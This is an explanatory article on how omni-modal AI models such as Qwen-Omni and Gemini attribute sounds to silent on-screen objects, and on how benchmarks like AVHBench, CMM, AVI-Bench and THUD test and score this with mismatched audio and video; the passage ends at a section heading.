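# Mismatched sound and picture: tests of cross-modal hallucination in omni-modal AI models

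## How models take in sound and picture, and what a mismatch test is

An omni-modal model is a language model that accepts video frames, audio and text in one input. Prominent examples are Google's Gemini models and the Qwen-Omni series from Alibaba's Qwen Team. Researchers also call these models audio-visual LLMs (large language models) or omnimodal LLMs. Cross-modal hallucination is an error in which such a model attributes something to a video's sound or picture when only the other suggests it. Typically, the model names a sound that is not in the recording because a likely source of that sound is on screen. Researchers test for this error with clips whose sound and picture do not match.

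The example from here on is a scene that Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) used to illustrate the problem in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* A blue car and a woman walking a dog are in view but silent, and the only sound is the siren of an ambulance that never enters the frame. According to Selvakumar and colleagues, who worked mainly with the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Omni, current models asked to describe what they see and hear frequently add a running engine and a barking dog, and leave out the siren. A self-driving car would need to register the siren more than anything else in the clip.

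### From frames and audio to the next word

A language model operates on a sequence of tokens, short units of text that the software turns into vectors (lists of numbers). Sound and pictures need an extra step to take this form. An encoder, a network that its developers usually train beforehand on one kind of signal, converts the raw signal into vectors. An adapter, a smaller learned component, then maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. After that the three inputs form one sequence, which Selvakumar and colleagues write as

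$$E = [E_V, E_A, E_t]$$

for the visual, audio and text vectors.

*Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that appears throughout the mismatch studies, processes sound and picture. The model resamples the soundtrack to 16,000 measurements per second and converts it into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands. The audio encoder then turns roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound into one vector, or audio token, which gives about 25 tokens per second. The vision encoder cuts each frame into small square patches and merges the tokens from each two-by-two block of patches into one. A ten-second version of the siren scene therefore contributes about 250 audio tokens, plus the merged patch tokens from every sampled frame.

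The two streams (the picture and the sound of a clip) do not simply follow one another. Qwen2.5-Omni divides the clip into two-second chunks and places the picture tokens of each chunk before its sound tokens. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026), a paper on compressing these inputs, gives the order as

$$X = [V_1, A_1, V_2, A_2, \ldots, V_T, A_T].$$

Each token also has a position code that advances one step every 40 milliseconds, so a patch and a slice of sound from the same moment have matching time codes. In the siren scene, the tokens for the first two seconds of siren come directly after the patches that show the car and the dog.

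The newer Qwen3-Omni drops the fixed two-second chunks and aligns the streams by absolute time, according to *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). In Qwen3.5-Omni, each audio token covers about 160 milliseconds, and the model receives written timestamps in seconds before each stretch of video. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) explains that time codes alone became too sparse in long videos. These choices affect any test of timing because they determine how precisely the model can place a sound in time relative to a visible event. The trade site PPC Land reported in September 2026 that Gemini takes one frame per second by default. At that rate, a dog's mouth can open and close for a bark between two frames. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* page lists 70 tokens per frame at default resolution for one group of models.

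Once the sequence is in place, it passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets every token's vector take in information from the tokens before it, with learned weights. After the last layer the model turns the final vector $h$ into one score per vocabulary entry and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$z = W_U h + b, \qquad p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}.$$

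Here $W_U$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $p(w)$ is the probability that $w$ comes next. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

This arithmetic doesn't tie the word "barking" to the audio tokens. Its probability can rise because the audio tokens encode a bark, because the patches show a dog, or because "dog" and "barking" often occur together in the training text. Training could teach the model to keep these influences separate, but most of the training data does little to encourage this. In its second stage of pre-training, Qwen2.5-Omni received an additional 800 billion tokens of image and video data, 300 billion of audio data and 100 billion of video with audio. Only the last kind presents both streams together, and in ordinary footage they mostly agree. The training data would therefore rarely have paired a silent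 dog with the sound of a siren, though these counts don't show which stream the finished model will favour.

A tester also has to confirm that the model receives the sound. Kim and Seo (2025), in *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?*, point out that the widely used LLaVA and Qwen-VL model families discard the soundtrack by default. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 out of their main comparison because the interface they used did not accept audio with video. According to PPC Land, Gemini's newer agentic mode fetches only whichever of the frames, audio and transcript the query seems to require, so a wrong answer about a sound might mean that the model never loaded the audio.

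### Why ordinary video cannot settle the matter

If the dog in the scene does bark and a model reports barking, the report is correct, but a tester learns almost nothing about whether the model used the sound, because a model working from the picture alone would have given the same answer. A congruent clip, one that plays its own original soundtrack, usually has the same information in its sound and its picture. Wen and colleagues call the resulting false competence an audio-visual Clever Hans effect, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it.

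Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, state precisely what a test would have to establish. Let $Q$ be the question, $M_d$ the stream it asks about and $M_{\bar d}$ the other stream. A model uses the right stream if its distribution over answers $A$ stays the same whatever the other stream contains:

$$p(A \mid Q, M_d, M_{\bar d}) = p(A \mid Q, M_d, M'_{\bar d}) \quad \text{for every } M'_{\bar d}.$$

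When a model is asked "what do you hear?", its answer should stay the same if only the picture changes, from a dog to an empty pavement. Accuracy on natural clips cannot test this, because their sound and picture vary together.

Audits of existing benchmarks suggest that the worry is a practical one. Kim and Seo gave the August 2024 version of GPT-4o a single frame from the middle of each video, with no sound, and counted a question as solvable if the model answered it correctly in two separate runs. About 76% of the questions were solvable in AVQA, a benchmark designed for audio-visual questions, compared with about 45% in Music-AVQA, 4% in WorldSense and 1% in AVSpeakerBench. Using a more generous test, *EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports higher shares for WorldSense: 14.4% of its questions can be answered correctly from the text alone, 14.2% from the audio alone and 15.7%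 from the video alone. Hu, Yao and colleagues caution that these figures depend on the models they used and are not a strict ratio of shortcuts. Both audits measure the questions, so they show that a model can score high on AVQA without the soundtrack, but not that any particular omni-modal model ignores it.

### Two directions of error and three kinds of edit

The siren scene is an incongruent clip, one whose sound and picture do not belong together, so a wrong answer gives some evidence of where the error came from. It has the silent visible objects (the car and the dog) and the off-screen sound (the siren) that the tests rely on. The questions in the table follow the templates of *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of yes-or-no questions.

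| Question about the siren scene | Right answer | Wrong answer | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dog making sound in the audio? | No | Yes | Video-driven audio hallucination |
| Is the ambulance visible in the video? | No | Yes | Audio-driven video hallucination |
| Is the siren making sound in the audio? | Yes | No | Omission |

In video-driven audio hallucination, the model reports a sound that the picture suggests but the audio does not contain. In audio-driven video hallucination, it reports an object or event that the sound suggests but the picture does not show. The omission in the last row often accompanies the invented bark, but a test that counts only invented sounds will miss it.

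Naturally occurring clips in which every audible source is out of view are rare and hard to collect in quantity, as Selvakumar and colleagues note. Researchers therefore manufacture incongruent clips by editing soundtracks. Wen and colleagues write a video as $v = (x, a)$, picture and audio, and define three edits:

$$\text{Mute}(v) = (x, \varnothing), \qquad \text{Swap}(v, v') = (x, a'), \qquad \text{Shift}(v; \Delta) = (x, a^{+\Delta}).$$

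An ordinary recording of the same street can illustrate what they do. In it, the car's engine runs and the dog barks once, four seconds in.

- The muted clip keeps the picture and replaces the soundtrack with silence. The right answer to "what do you hear?" is "nothing", and any engine or bark in the answer must have come from somewhere other than the audio.
- The swapped clip keeps the picture and takes its soundtrack from another video. With the audio of a passing ambulance, it becomes the siren scene.
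- The shifted clip keeps both streams and moves the sound in time. With $\Delta = +2$ seconds the bark arrives at second six, when the dog's mouth is closed, and a negative $\Delta$ would make the bark early.

The edits suit different questions. A shift only works when a visible event fixes the moment at which the sound should occur. No viewer could detect a two-second delay to the siren in the original siren scene, because nothing on screen shows when the ambulance should pass. With a swap, the added siren could come from an ambulance just out of view, so if a tester asks whether sound and picture match, "yes" is a defensible answer even though an editor assembled the clip. Wen and colleagues guard against this by choosing substitute audio that is physically inconsistent with the visible event. Asking "What do you hear?" also avoids the problem, because the answer is a siren wherever the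 siren came from.

### Questions with a right answer and questions without one

"What do you hear?" still has a definite correct answer after a swap because it specifies a stream. "What is happening?" does not specify one, so for the siren scene, one model might answer "a woman is walking her dog" and another "an ambulance is passing", and both would be right. A test can use the first question to measure error and the second to measure preference, meaning which stream the answer follows when the two disagree.

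Ma and Lin work with still images and sound. They take two real samples that have different answers to the same question and combine their images and sounds in all four ways, which gives two original pairings and two mismatched ones. If the question is about the sound, such as whether a cello is audible, each combination gets the answer its audio supports. If it is about the image, each gets the answer its image supports. The question "Is the cello in the video always playing?" needs both, so the mismatched combinations have no known label, and Ma and Lin leave them out.

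Preference studies deliberately use questions that favour neither stream. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, combine a written statement, a still image and a sound from three unrelated categories and ask which option best describes what the example is mainly about. Each of the three options matches exactly one input. Accuracy has no meaning here, so Yan and colleagues report a modality selection rate,

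$$\text{MSR}(m) = \frac{\text{number of items on which the answer matches input } m}{\text{number of items}},$$

where an even split among three inputs gives 33.3% each. A picture rate of 80% would be strong visual dominance, the tendency of answers to follow the picture. It would not be an 80% error rate, and the same model might still name the siren correctly when asked only about the sound.

A model's preference for one modality may also not be a stable trait. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), a study of conflicts between text and images, found that the direction of preference changed with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the make-up of the evidence. It concluded that modality preference is better understood as an artifact of the evaluation setup. The study did not cover sound, but a selection rate for sound against picture deserves the same suspicion until someone has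 varied the order and the wording.

A model can make an error when asked to "describe what you see and hear", even though the request sounds open-ended, because it names both streams and a grader can check the description of each one separately.

### Scoring yes-or-no answers

Many error tests use yes-or-no questions, and the scores can mislead badly. Let TP be the number of questions where the thing is present and the model answers "yes", and FN the number where it is present and the model answers "no". Let FP be the number where the thing is absent and the model answers "yes", and TN the number where it is absent and the model answers "no". With $N$ questions in total,

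$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{N}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP},$$

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{yes-rate} = \frac{TP + FP}{N},$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP + FN} + \frac{TN}{TN + FP}\right).$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" to all 100 questions in a test, 50 about sounds that are present and 50 about sounds that are absent. Then TP = 50, FP = 50, and FN and TN are both zero. Accuracy is 50/100, or 50%. Recall is 50/50, or 100%. Precision is 50%, so F1 is (2 × 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or 66.7%. The yes-rate is 100%, and balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%. Recall alone would make the model look excellent, and even the F1 score makes it look partly successful.

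Kim and colleagues asked models whether the sound and picture of a clip matched, after swapping the soundtrack in half the clips. Two early audio-visual models, Video-LLaMA and ImageBind-LLM, answered yes 100% of the time, which gave both 50.0% accuracy, 100% recall and 66.7% F1.

The distortion grows on an unbalanced set. With 80 present sounds and 20 absent ones, the same always-yes model reaches 80% accuracy and an F1 of 88.9%, while its balanced accuracy stays at 50%. A perfect model has a yes-rate of 50% on the balanced set and 80% on this one, so the yes-rate indicates yes-bias (a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the clip contains) only when it is reported with the true share of "yes" answers.

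Balanced accuracy still does not distinguish yes-bias from visual dominance. Suppose every question concerns a visible object, and half the objects are silent. A model that ignores the audio and answers "yes" for anything on screen will answer "yes" every time, so its scores will match those above. The siren scene shows which extra questions distinguish the two.

| Question | Right answer | Always-yes model | Picture-only model |
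|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dog making sound? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the siren making sound? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is a piano making sound? | No | Yes | No |

Both models fail the dog question, the standard test for video-driven audio hallucination, so it cannot distinguish them. Asking about an off-screen sound, or something absent from both streams, can show whether the "yes" came from the picture or from a habit of agreeing.

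## Yes-or-no questions about silent objects and off-screen sounds

The templates behind the siren-scene questions come from AVHBench, which Kim and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They describe it as the first benchmark designed for cross-modal hallucination in audio-visual models. Its scores depend heavily on its labels. For example, a question about a silent dog is useful only if there is good evidence that the dog was silent.

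### From source clips to labelled questions

Kim and colleagues started with the test portions of two existing datasets. VALOR has about 32,000 videos of everyday surroundings, with captions that describe both sight and sound. AudioCaps has about 50,000 clips, with captions that describe only the sound. Many ordinary clips contain no off-screen sound, so the researchers added 1,030 swapped clips, each with the soundtrack of a different video, to the 1,106 real ones. Nearly half of the 2,136 clips therefore have deliberately mismatched sound and picture.

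Next, an image-tagging model called RAM++ listed the objects on screen in each clip. GPT-4 received this list with the human-written caption and three worked examples, and sorted the contents into visible sound sources, visible silent objects, off-screen sound sources, and the sounds from the visible and off-screen sources. In effect, its instructions were to treat anything in both the caption and the tags as a visible source, anything only in the caption as off screen, and anything only in the tags as silent. In the siren scene, the tags would include the car and the dog and the caption would mention only a siren, so GPT-4 would label the car and the dog silent and the ambulance off screen.

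This rule can mislabel both objects and sounds. If the caption doesn't mention a quiet engine, the car counts as silent, and if the tagger misses a half-hidden ambulance, the siren counts as off-screen. Human annotators had to catch such cases. In one clip, RAM++ tagged a plane that did not appear in the video, and the plane stayed on the list of silent objects until an annotator removed it.

A rule-based program then turned the lists into questions for two of the four tasks:

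- "Is the {object} visible in the video?" Every object in these questions is audible. The "yes" items are visible sources and the "no" items are off-screen sources.
- "Is the {object} making sound in the audio?" Every object in these questions is visible. The "yes" items are visible sources and the "no" items are silent objects.

As a result, an object's presence in the other stream gives no clue to the answer. This rule excludes the question about the audible but unseen siren, which would distinguish a model that uses only the picture from one that always answers yes. But the paper's opening illustration includes a question of this kind, about whether an off-screen bird is making sound, with the answer "yes". Kim and colleagues don't say how many such questions the dataset has, so it is safest to assume that the sound questions cannot distinguish yes-bias from visual dominance without some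 further control.

In the matching task, the model must say whether the contexts of the video and the audio match. The correct answer is "yes" for every real clip and "no" for every swapped one. Because the swaps are random, a few soundtracks presumably suit their new picture by chance, as birdsong would suit a garden. In the remaining task, the model describes what it sees and hears, and the graders compare the description with a reference caption.

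| Task | Questions | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility (audio-driven video hallucination) | 1,136 | 568 | 568 |
| Sound (video-driven audio hallucination) | 2,290 | 1,145 | 1,145 |
| Matching | 1,876 | 938 | 938 |
| Total | 5,302 | 2,651 | 2,651 |

The preprint's introduction gives totals of 5,816 questions and 1,238 reference captions, but its statistics table gives 5,302 and 1,106. The conference version gives the lower figures in both places, so those are the ones to use.

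Three annotators checked the finished questions. The first reviewed the automatic answers. The second did the same, but with about 10% of the answers deliberately made wrong to test attention, and corrected nearly all of those. The third answered from scratch, and the majority vote became the label. All three agreed on 94.4% of the questions. Kim and colleagues report that the process changed roughly 20% of the answers, which suggests that about one in five unchecked labels from this pipeline would be wrong. The training set they built for fine-tuning experiments had no human check.

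### The results of 2024

Kim and colleagues tested six research models published in 2023 and 2024. They asked the visibility and sound questions with both audio and video, then with only the stream that the question concerns, and then with written captions in place of both. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where random guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Visibility: both streams | Visibility: picture only | Visibility: captions | Sound: both streams | Sound: audio only | Sound: captions |
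|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-InstructBLIP | 18.1 | 46.0 | 60.7 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 59.8 |
| ImageBind-LLM | 50.3 | 52.6 | 54.3 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 57.8 |
| Video-LLaMA | 50.1 | 50.0 | 67.2 | 50.2 | 58.4 | 62.3 |
| ChatBridge | 52.9 | 56.5 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 52.6 | 61.1 |
| PandaGPT | 58.5 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 61.3 | 64.1 | 67.2 |
| OneLLM | 53.7 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 44.3 | 59.6 | 62.6 |

When given both audio and video, five of the six models scored between 50% and 59% on the visibility questions. Video-LLaMA scored 50% by answering "yes" to 99.9% of them, and it also answered "yes" to every sound question.

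Scores far below 50% are odd because guessing would get about half the answers right on a balanced yes-or-no test. The low scores probably arise because Kim and colleagues counted a response as wrong if the model gave no clear "yes" or "no" in five attempts. Non-answers may therefore account for most of X-InstructBLIP's errors on the sound questions, where its accuracy was 16.3%. The other published columns don't settle this. They give X-InstructBLIP a recall of 38.5% on the same questions, which on a balanced set implies an accuracy of at least 19.25%. The columns must therefore rest on different counts, and for the weakest models only the accuracy figures seem worth using.

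The near-random scores on sound questions are also unsurprising given how these models were trained. PandaGPT and Video-LLaMA received no audio data in training. Their developers relied on ImageBind, an encoder that places sounds and images in one shared space, and hoped that what the language model learned from images would carry over to sound. OneLLM's training never combined its modalities. The scores are therefore weak evidence about a model like Qwen2.5-Omni, whose training included large amounts of audio.

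Removing the stream the question did not ask about raised accuracy in eleven of the twelve comparisons. On visibility questions, OneLLM rose from near chance (53.7%) to 76.5%, while X-InstructBLIP rose from 18.1% to 46.0%, still below chance. Replacing the audio and video with captions gave higher accuracy than using both streams or a single stream in all twelve comparisons. The captions came from PLLaVA, a video-only model, and LTU, an audio-only model, and Kim and colleagues fed them straight to the language model inside each system. They conclude that language models have a limited capacity for complex multimodal signals. The results also fit a narrower explanation. The language models could evidently answer when given the content in words, so the weak part may have been the encoders and adapters that were supposed to deliver that content.

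### Telling poor hearing from a false "yes" that the picture caused

If a model wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether a silent dog in the picture is barking, the picture may have misled it, or it may be bad at recognising the absence of a bark with or without a picture. Asking the same questions with and without the picture separates these explanations, but overall accuracy is the wrong measure to compare because it mixes gains on present sounds with losses on absent ones.

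Kim and colleagues supply what is needed in an appendix on three newer models from 2024. Let $a$ be accuracy, $r$ recall (the share of present sounds that get a "yes") and $f$ the false-yes rate (the share of absent sounds that get a "yes"). With equal numbers of present and absent sounds,

$$a = \frac{r + (1 - f)}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = 1 + r - 2a.$$

For Video-LLaMA2 with both streams, $a$ = 74.2% and $r$ = 86.6%, which gives $f$ = 38.2%. The table shows the same calculation for all three models, and the results agree with the yes-rates that Kim and colleagues published.

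| Model, sound questions | Accuracy: audio only → with picture | "Yes" to present sounds | "Yes" to absent sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-SALMONN | 66.5 → 65.2 | 56.8 → 76.9 | 23.8 → 46.5 |
| Video-LLaMA2 | 79.8 → 74.2 | 76.4 → 86.6 | 16.8 → 38.2 |
| Gemini Flash | 65.2 → 63.0 | 94.3 → 94.7 | 63.9 → 68.7 |

Video-SALMONN answered "yes" far more often when it could see the object. This raised its accuracy when the object was making a sound and lowered it when the object was silent, so its overall accuracy barely changed. For Video-LLaMA2, the picture more than doubled the false-yes rate. Both patterns are what we would expect from visual dominance.

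Gemini Flash, by contrast, said "yes" to 63.9% of the questions about absent sounds even without a picture, and adding the picture raised that by only about five percentage points. Most of its errors on the "video-driven audio hallucination" test therefore came from a general tendency to answer "yes" or from weak sound recognition, rather than from the video, and a fix aimed at the picture would not have removed them.

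### CMM and its two proposed causes

In *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024) proposed two reasons why a picture can lead a model to report a sound, and built a benchmark, usually called CMM, around them.

One proposed cause is over-reliance on unimodal priors, in which a model falls back on familiar patterns from one input and neglects the others. In an example of visual dominance, a man plans a woodworking project with a hammer in sight. The soundtrack has only his voice and birdsong, but models report the sound of hammering. In an example of audio dominance, models hear thunder and report lightning that never appears. In language dominance, models fall back on general knowledge. When shown a video of someone skateboarding with tiny shoes on their fingers, models agree that they saw shoes worn on feet.

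The other proposed cause is spurious inter-modality correlation, a false association that the model picked up because two things often occur together in training data. If captions that mention birdsong often accompany pictures of trees, a model may report a tree whenever birds sing. Leng and colleagues measure how closely two items go together with a co-occurrence score,

$$\text{CoScore} = \sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j}.$$

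Here $n_i$ and $n_j$ count the captions that mention each item of a pair, $n_{ij}$ counts those that mention both, and the sum covers every pair in the sample. If 1,000 captions mention trees, 500 mention birdsong and 300 mention both, the pair contributes 300/1,500, or 0.2. Across three open models (FAVOR, GroundingGPT and VideoLLaMA2), hallucinated answers had higher scores than correct ones.

Each cause has three subcategories of 200 samples, and each sample has two questions, one about something present and one about something absent. That makes 1,200 samples and 2,400 questions, in the forms "Did you see [object or event] in the video?" and "Did you hear [event] in the audio?". Three of the six subcategories (visual dominance, audio dominance and the associations across all three inputs) use clips with both sound and picture. The other three use silent video or audio alone, so only half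 of the samples behind an overall CMM score test the conflict between sound and picture.

For the visual and audio dominance items, Leng and colleagues took clips from AudioCaps. They used one model to extract objects from the audio captions and another to list the objects in the frames, then kept the mismatches and checked them by hand. This is close to the method used for AVHBench, which also took its clips from AudioCaps.

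CMM reports two scores, which average to balanced accuracy. Perception accuracy (PA) is recall, and hallucination resistance (HR) is the share of questions about absent things that the model answers "no". Reporting the two separately is better than reporting one accuracy figure, because a model that always answers "yes" gets a PA of 100 and an HR of 0.

| Model (2024) | Visual dominance: PA / HR | Audio dominance: PA / HR | Audio-only clips: PA / HR |
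|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.5 / 34.0 | 90.5 / 82.0 | 94.0 / 14.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.0 / 36.5 | 90.5 / 86.5 | 88.5 / 39.5 |
| Reka Core | 35.6 / 69.4 | 80.8 / 82.7 | 25.0 / 76.0 |
| GroundingGPT | 99.5 / 1.0 | 98.5 / 23.5 | 100 / 0.0 |
| FAVOR | 89.0 / 21.5 | 92.0 / 43.5 | 94.5 / 45.0 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 62.0 / 75.5 | 80.0 / 90.0 | 77.5 / 94.0 |

All six models rejected false claims about sights more often than false claims about sounds. Leng and colleagues attribute this to the greater volume of visual training data and a visual bias in the joint video-audio data. The last column complicates that explanation, because Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected only 14.5% of the false claims about sound when there was no picture to mislead it, compared with 34.0% when there was one. The two columns are not a controlled comparison, since the questions differ and the audio-only items include hard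 ones, such as whether a whimpering dog barked. But the pattern is consistent with the Gemini Flash result on AVHBench, where the questions were identical. The Gemini models of 2024 tended to confirm sounds whether or not there was a picture.

The distinction between the two causes is also less clear than the benchmark's layout suggests. Leng and colleagues assigned each item to a cause when they wrote it, not based on how models behaved. Their evidence for over-reliance consists of single cases on VideoLLaMA2. As they increasingly blurred the video in the visual dominance case, a false "yes" became less likely and a correct "no" more likely. Blurring would have the same effect if the model had learned to associate hammers with hammering, because it hides the hammer either way. In the siren scene, over-relying on the picture of the dog and associating dogs with barking may be two descriptions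 of one error. CMM is more useful as a set of paired questions than as a way to identify why a model fails.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

AVHBench and CMM first tested models that developers have since replaced several times. The broadest newer comparison is *AVI-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 28 omni-modal models on 14 tasks. Two of the tasks, with 250 items each, use reformatted existing data to test audio-driven video hallucination and video-driven audio hallucination. The newest Gemini model in the comparison is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predates Gemini 3 Pro.

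| Model | Visibility | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.2 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.8 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.2 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 82.4 | 77.6 |
| Ola (7B) | 79.2 | 83.2 |
| Baichuan-Omni (7B) | 74.0 | 54.4 |
| People (six participants) | 97.0 | 99.5 |

From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose by 18 points on sound, where the 2024 models were weakest, but hardly changed on visibility. Still, 19 of the 28 models scored lower on sound than on visibility. People found the sound questions nearly trivial, but the human figures come from a pilot on a subset of the tasks, and participants could replay the clips as often as they liked.

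With 250 items, a score near 80% carries a sampling error of about five points either way. That leaves Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-Omni and Ola indistinguishable on sound, and it is striking that two open models with 7 billion parameters are level with the strongest Gemini model in the comparison. A score of 80.8% also flatters any model, because guessing earns 50%. Wang and colleagues correct for this elsewhere in the paper by rescaling each score $m$ against its chance level $c$:

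$$\tilde{m} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{m - c}{100 - c} \cdot 100\right).$$

With $c = 50$, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.8 becomes 61.6 and Baichuan-Omni's 54.4 becomes 8.8. The human score of 99.5 becomes 99.

Comparing these figures with older ones is risky. Video-LLaMA2 scored 75.2% on visibility when Kim and colleagues tested it and 44.8% in AVI-Bench, while OneLLM rose from 53.7% to 79.6%. Differences in the items, prompts, number of frames and treatment of unclear answers may explain part of this. These differences of 25 to 30 points for the same model are larger than most differences between models. Anyone who reports that a new decoding method or further training improves AVHBench or CMM scores therefore needs an uncorrected baseline from the same set-up, not one copied from another paper.

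### Can one stream, or a good caption, answer the questions?

Selvakumar and colleagues object that many AVHBench items can be answered from one stream. This is true of questions such as "Is the dog making sound in the audio?", which a competent audio-only model can answer without the picture. Some items may not even need the audio. A worked example in the AVHBench paper lists a road among the silent objects, and most people asked whether a road is making a sound would guess "no" without listening. Kim and colleagues tested models with both streams, with one stream and with captions, but their tables include no run with the question alone, which would show how many items can be answered by guessing.

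The strongest evidence that good captions are enough comes from Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues (2026), in *TAC*, who built a model that writes timestamped captions of sound and then extended it to video as TAC-V. The extended system works in stages:

1. TAC lists the sound events in each 20-second stretch of audio, with start and end times, without access to the picture.
2. Another model, FLAM, gives each event a confidence score based on how well its description fits the audio.
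3. Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model, receives the list and two frames per second. It links sounds to visible sources, uses the frames to resolve doubtful sounds, and writes a single timeline.
4. A text-only language model reads the timeline and answers the question. It never receives the video or the audio.

With Gemini 3 Pro in the last stage, TAC-V scored 81.7% on AVHBench's visibility questions, 76.6% on its sound questions and 61.6% on matching. Kumar and colleagues present these results as significant gains, but on the first two tasks they compare against PandaGPT's 2024 scores of 58.5% and 61.3%. TAC-V is slightly behind Gemini Flash, which had already scored 83.3% on visibility in the AVHBench appendix, and slightly ahead of Video-LLaMA2, which had scored 74.2% on sound.

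The score depends heavily on the quality of the captions, however. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the same Gemini 3 Pro scored 46.2% on the sound questions with captions from Video-LLaMA2 and 41.4% with captions from Video-SALMONN 2. A text-only reasoner can't recover a sound that the captioner left out or reject one that it invented. TAC-V's advantage may come from the order of its stages, since TAC writes its list before any picture can influence it. If so, its success would support keeping the audio and visual streams apart, which would fit with what AVHBench is supposed to measure.

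Wang and colleagues reply to the one-stream objection that the second stream in the hallucination tasks is there to introduce an inconsistency. Removing it leaves ordinary question answering about a single stream, which is easier. On this view, the benchmark tests whether a model can resist interference, and its ability to combine evidence would have to be tested by other tasks.

The reply is sound in principle, but if it is right, models should do better with the misleading stream removed. Wang and colleagues say that most models do. In their own figures for 27 models, however, removing the second stream raised accuracy for 14 models on visibility questions and 13 on sound questions, which is half of the 54 comparisons. Among the stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.2% on sound questions with audio alone and 80.8% with the picture added, and Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 75.8% to 77.6%. Adding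 the picture lowered accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 77.2% to 70.8%, and for Baichuan-Omni, from 72.4% to 54.4%.

These figures don't show that the best models are immune, because a model's accuracy can stay level while it says "yes" more often to both present and absent sounds, as happened with Video-SALMONN. AVI-Bench reports only accuracy for these tasks, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done the same. The figures do rule out attributing Gemini's 19% error rate to the picture, since its error rate was 21% with audio alone.

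A high score on AVHBench's visibility or sound questions is not evidence that a model combines sight and sound. A low score can be evidence that one stream interferes with the other, but only if the model is also tested on the same items with a single stream, and present and absent sounds are counted separately.

Matching is the only yes-or-no task in AVHBench that requires both audio and video, and it was TAC-V's weakest. TAC-V scored 61.6%, barely above the 60.1% that OneLLM, the best of the six models on this task, scored in 2024. The labels may explain part of the difficulty, since a siren over a quiet street counts as a match if the camera recorded it there and as a mismatch if an editor added it.

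## Muting, swapping and delaying the soundtrack

AVHBench's matching task mixes real clips with swapped ones, so a wrong answer could come from a hard clip, a doubtful label or a failure to use the audio. A paired test removes much of that ambiguity. The tester shows a model a clip with its own soundtrack and asks a question, then changes only the soundtrack, repeats the question and scores the answer the same way. A fall in accuracy can then be attributed to the changed soundtrack.

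The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed the horse Clever Hans in a similar way, by comparing its answers when the questioner did and didn't know the solution. Hans answered the arithmetic questions correctly only when the questioner knew the solution. To look for the audio-visual version of this effect, Wen and colleagues built THUD (Temporal and Hallucination Unmasking Diagnostics), a paired test from May 2026 that applies all three edits (Mute, Swap and Shift) to the same kind of clip.

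Editing the soundtrack also changes the right answer, for example from "synchronised" to "the sound is late". A model that always answers "synchronised" will score 100% on intact clips and 0% on shifted ones, whether or not it uses the picture. A large fall in accuracy therefore shows that the answers didn't respond to the sound, but further evidence is needed to show what they did respond to.

### Building the test from clips of accidents

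THUD's clips come from Oops, a collection of real-life videos of people slipping, crashing on skis and breaking things. Accidents suit the test because the picture implies a loud sound at a definite moment. Since the clips were chosen for how strongly they suggest a sound, models would probably invent sounds less often on ordinary footage.

For each clip, Wen and colleagues record four labels,

$$z = (e^v, t^v, e^a, t^a),$$

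which are the visible event, the time at which it happens, the matching sound and the time of that sound. A Gemini model proposes all four. GPT and Claude then check the visual time from still frames, by picking the short stretch of video in which the event occurs, and a person checks the time of the sound. A clip passes automatically if the visual times agree within 0.8 seconds and the audio times within 0.5 seconds. People review the rest, correcting small differences and discarding events that have no clear moment or sounds that are too faint.

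The Shift test uses three copies of each clip: the original, one with the sound about two seconds late, and one with it about two seconds early. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a person falls at about 5.0 seconds but the impact is audible at about 3.1 seconds. For Swap, reviewers drop replacement soundtracks that are obviously unrelated or too close to the original. For Mute, the main text and the scoring instructions describe replacing the audio with silence, while an appendix on the released data describes removing the track. These aren't equivalent for a model like Qwen3-Omni, which would receive audio tokens encoding silence in the first case and possibly no audio tokens in the second.

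### Scores on intact and edited clips

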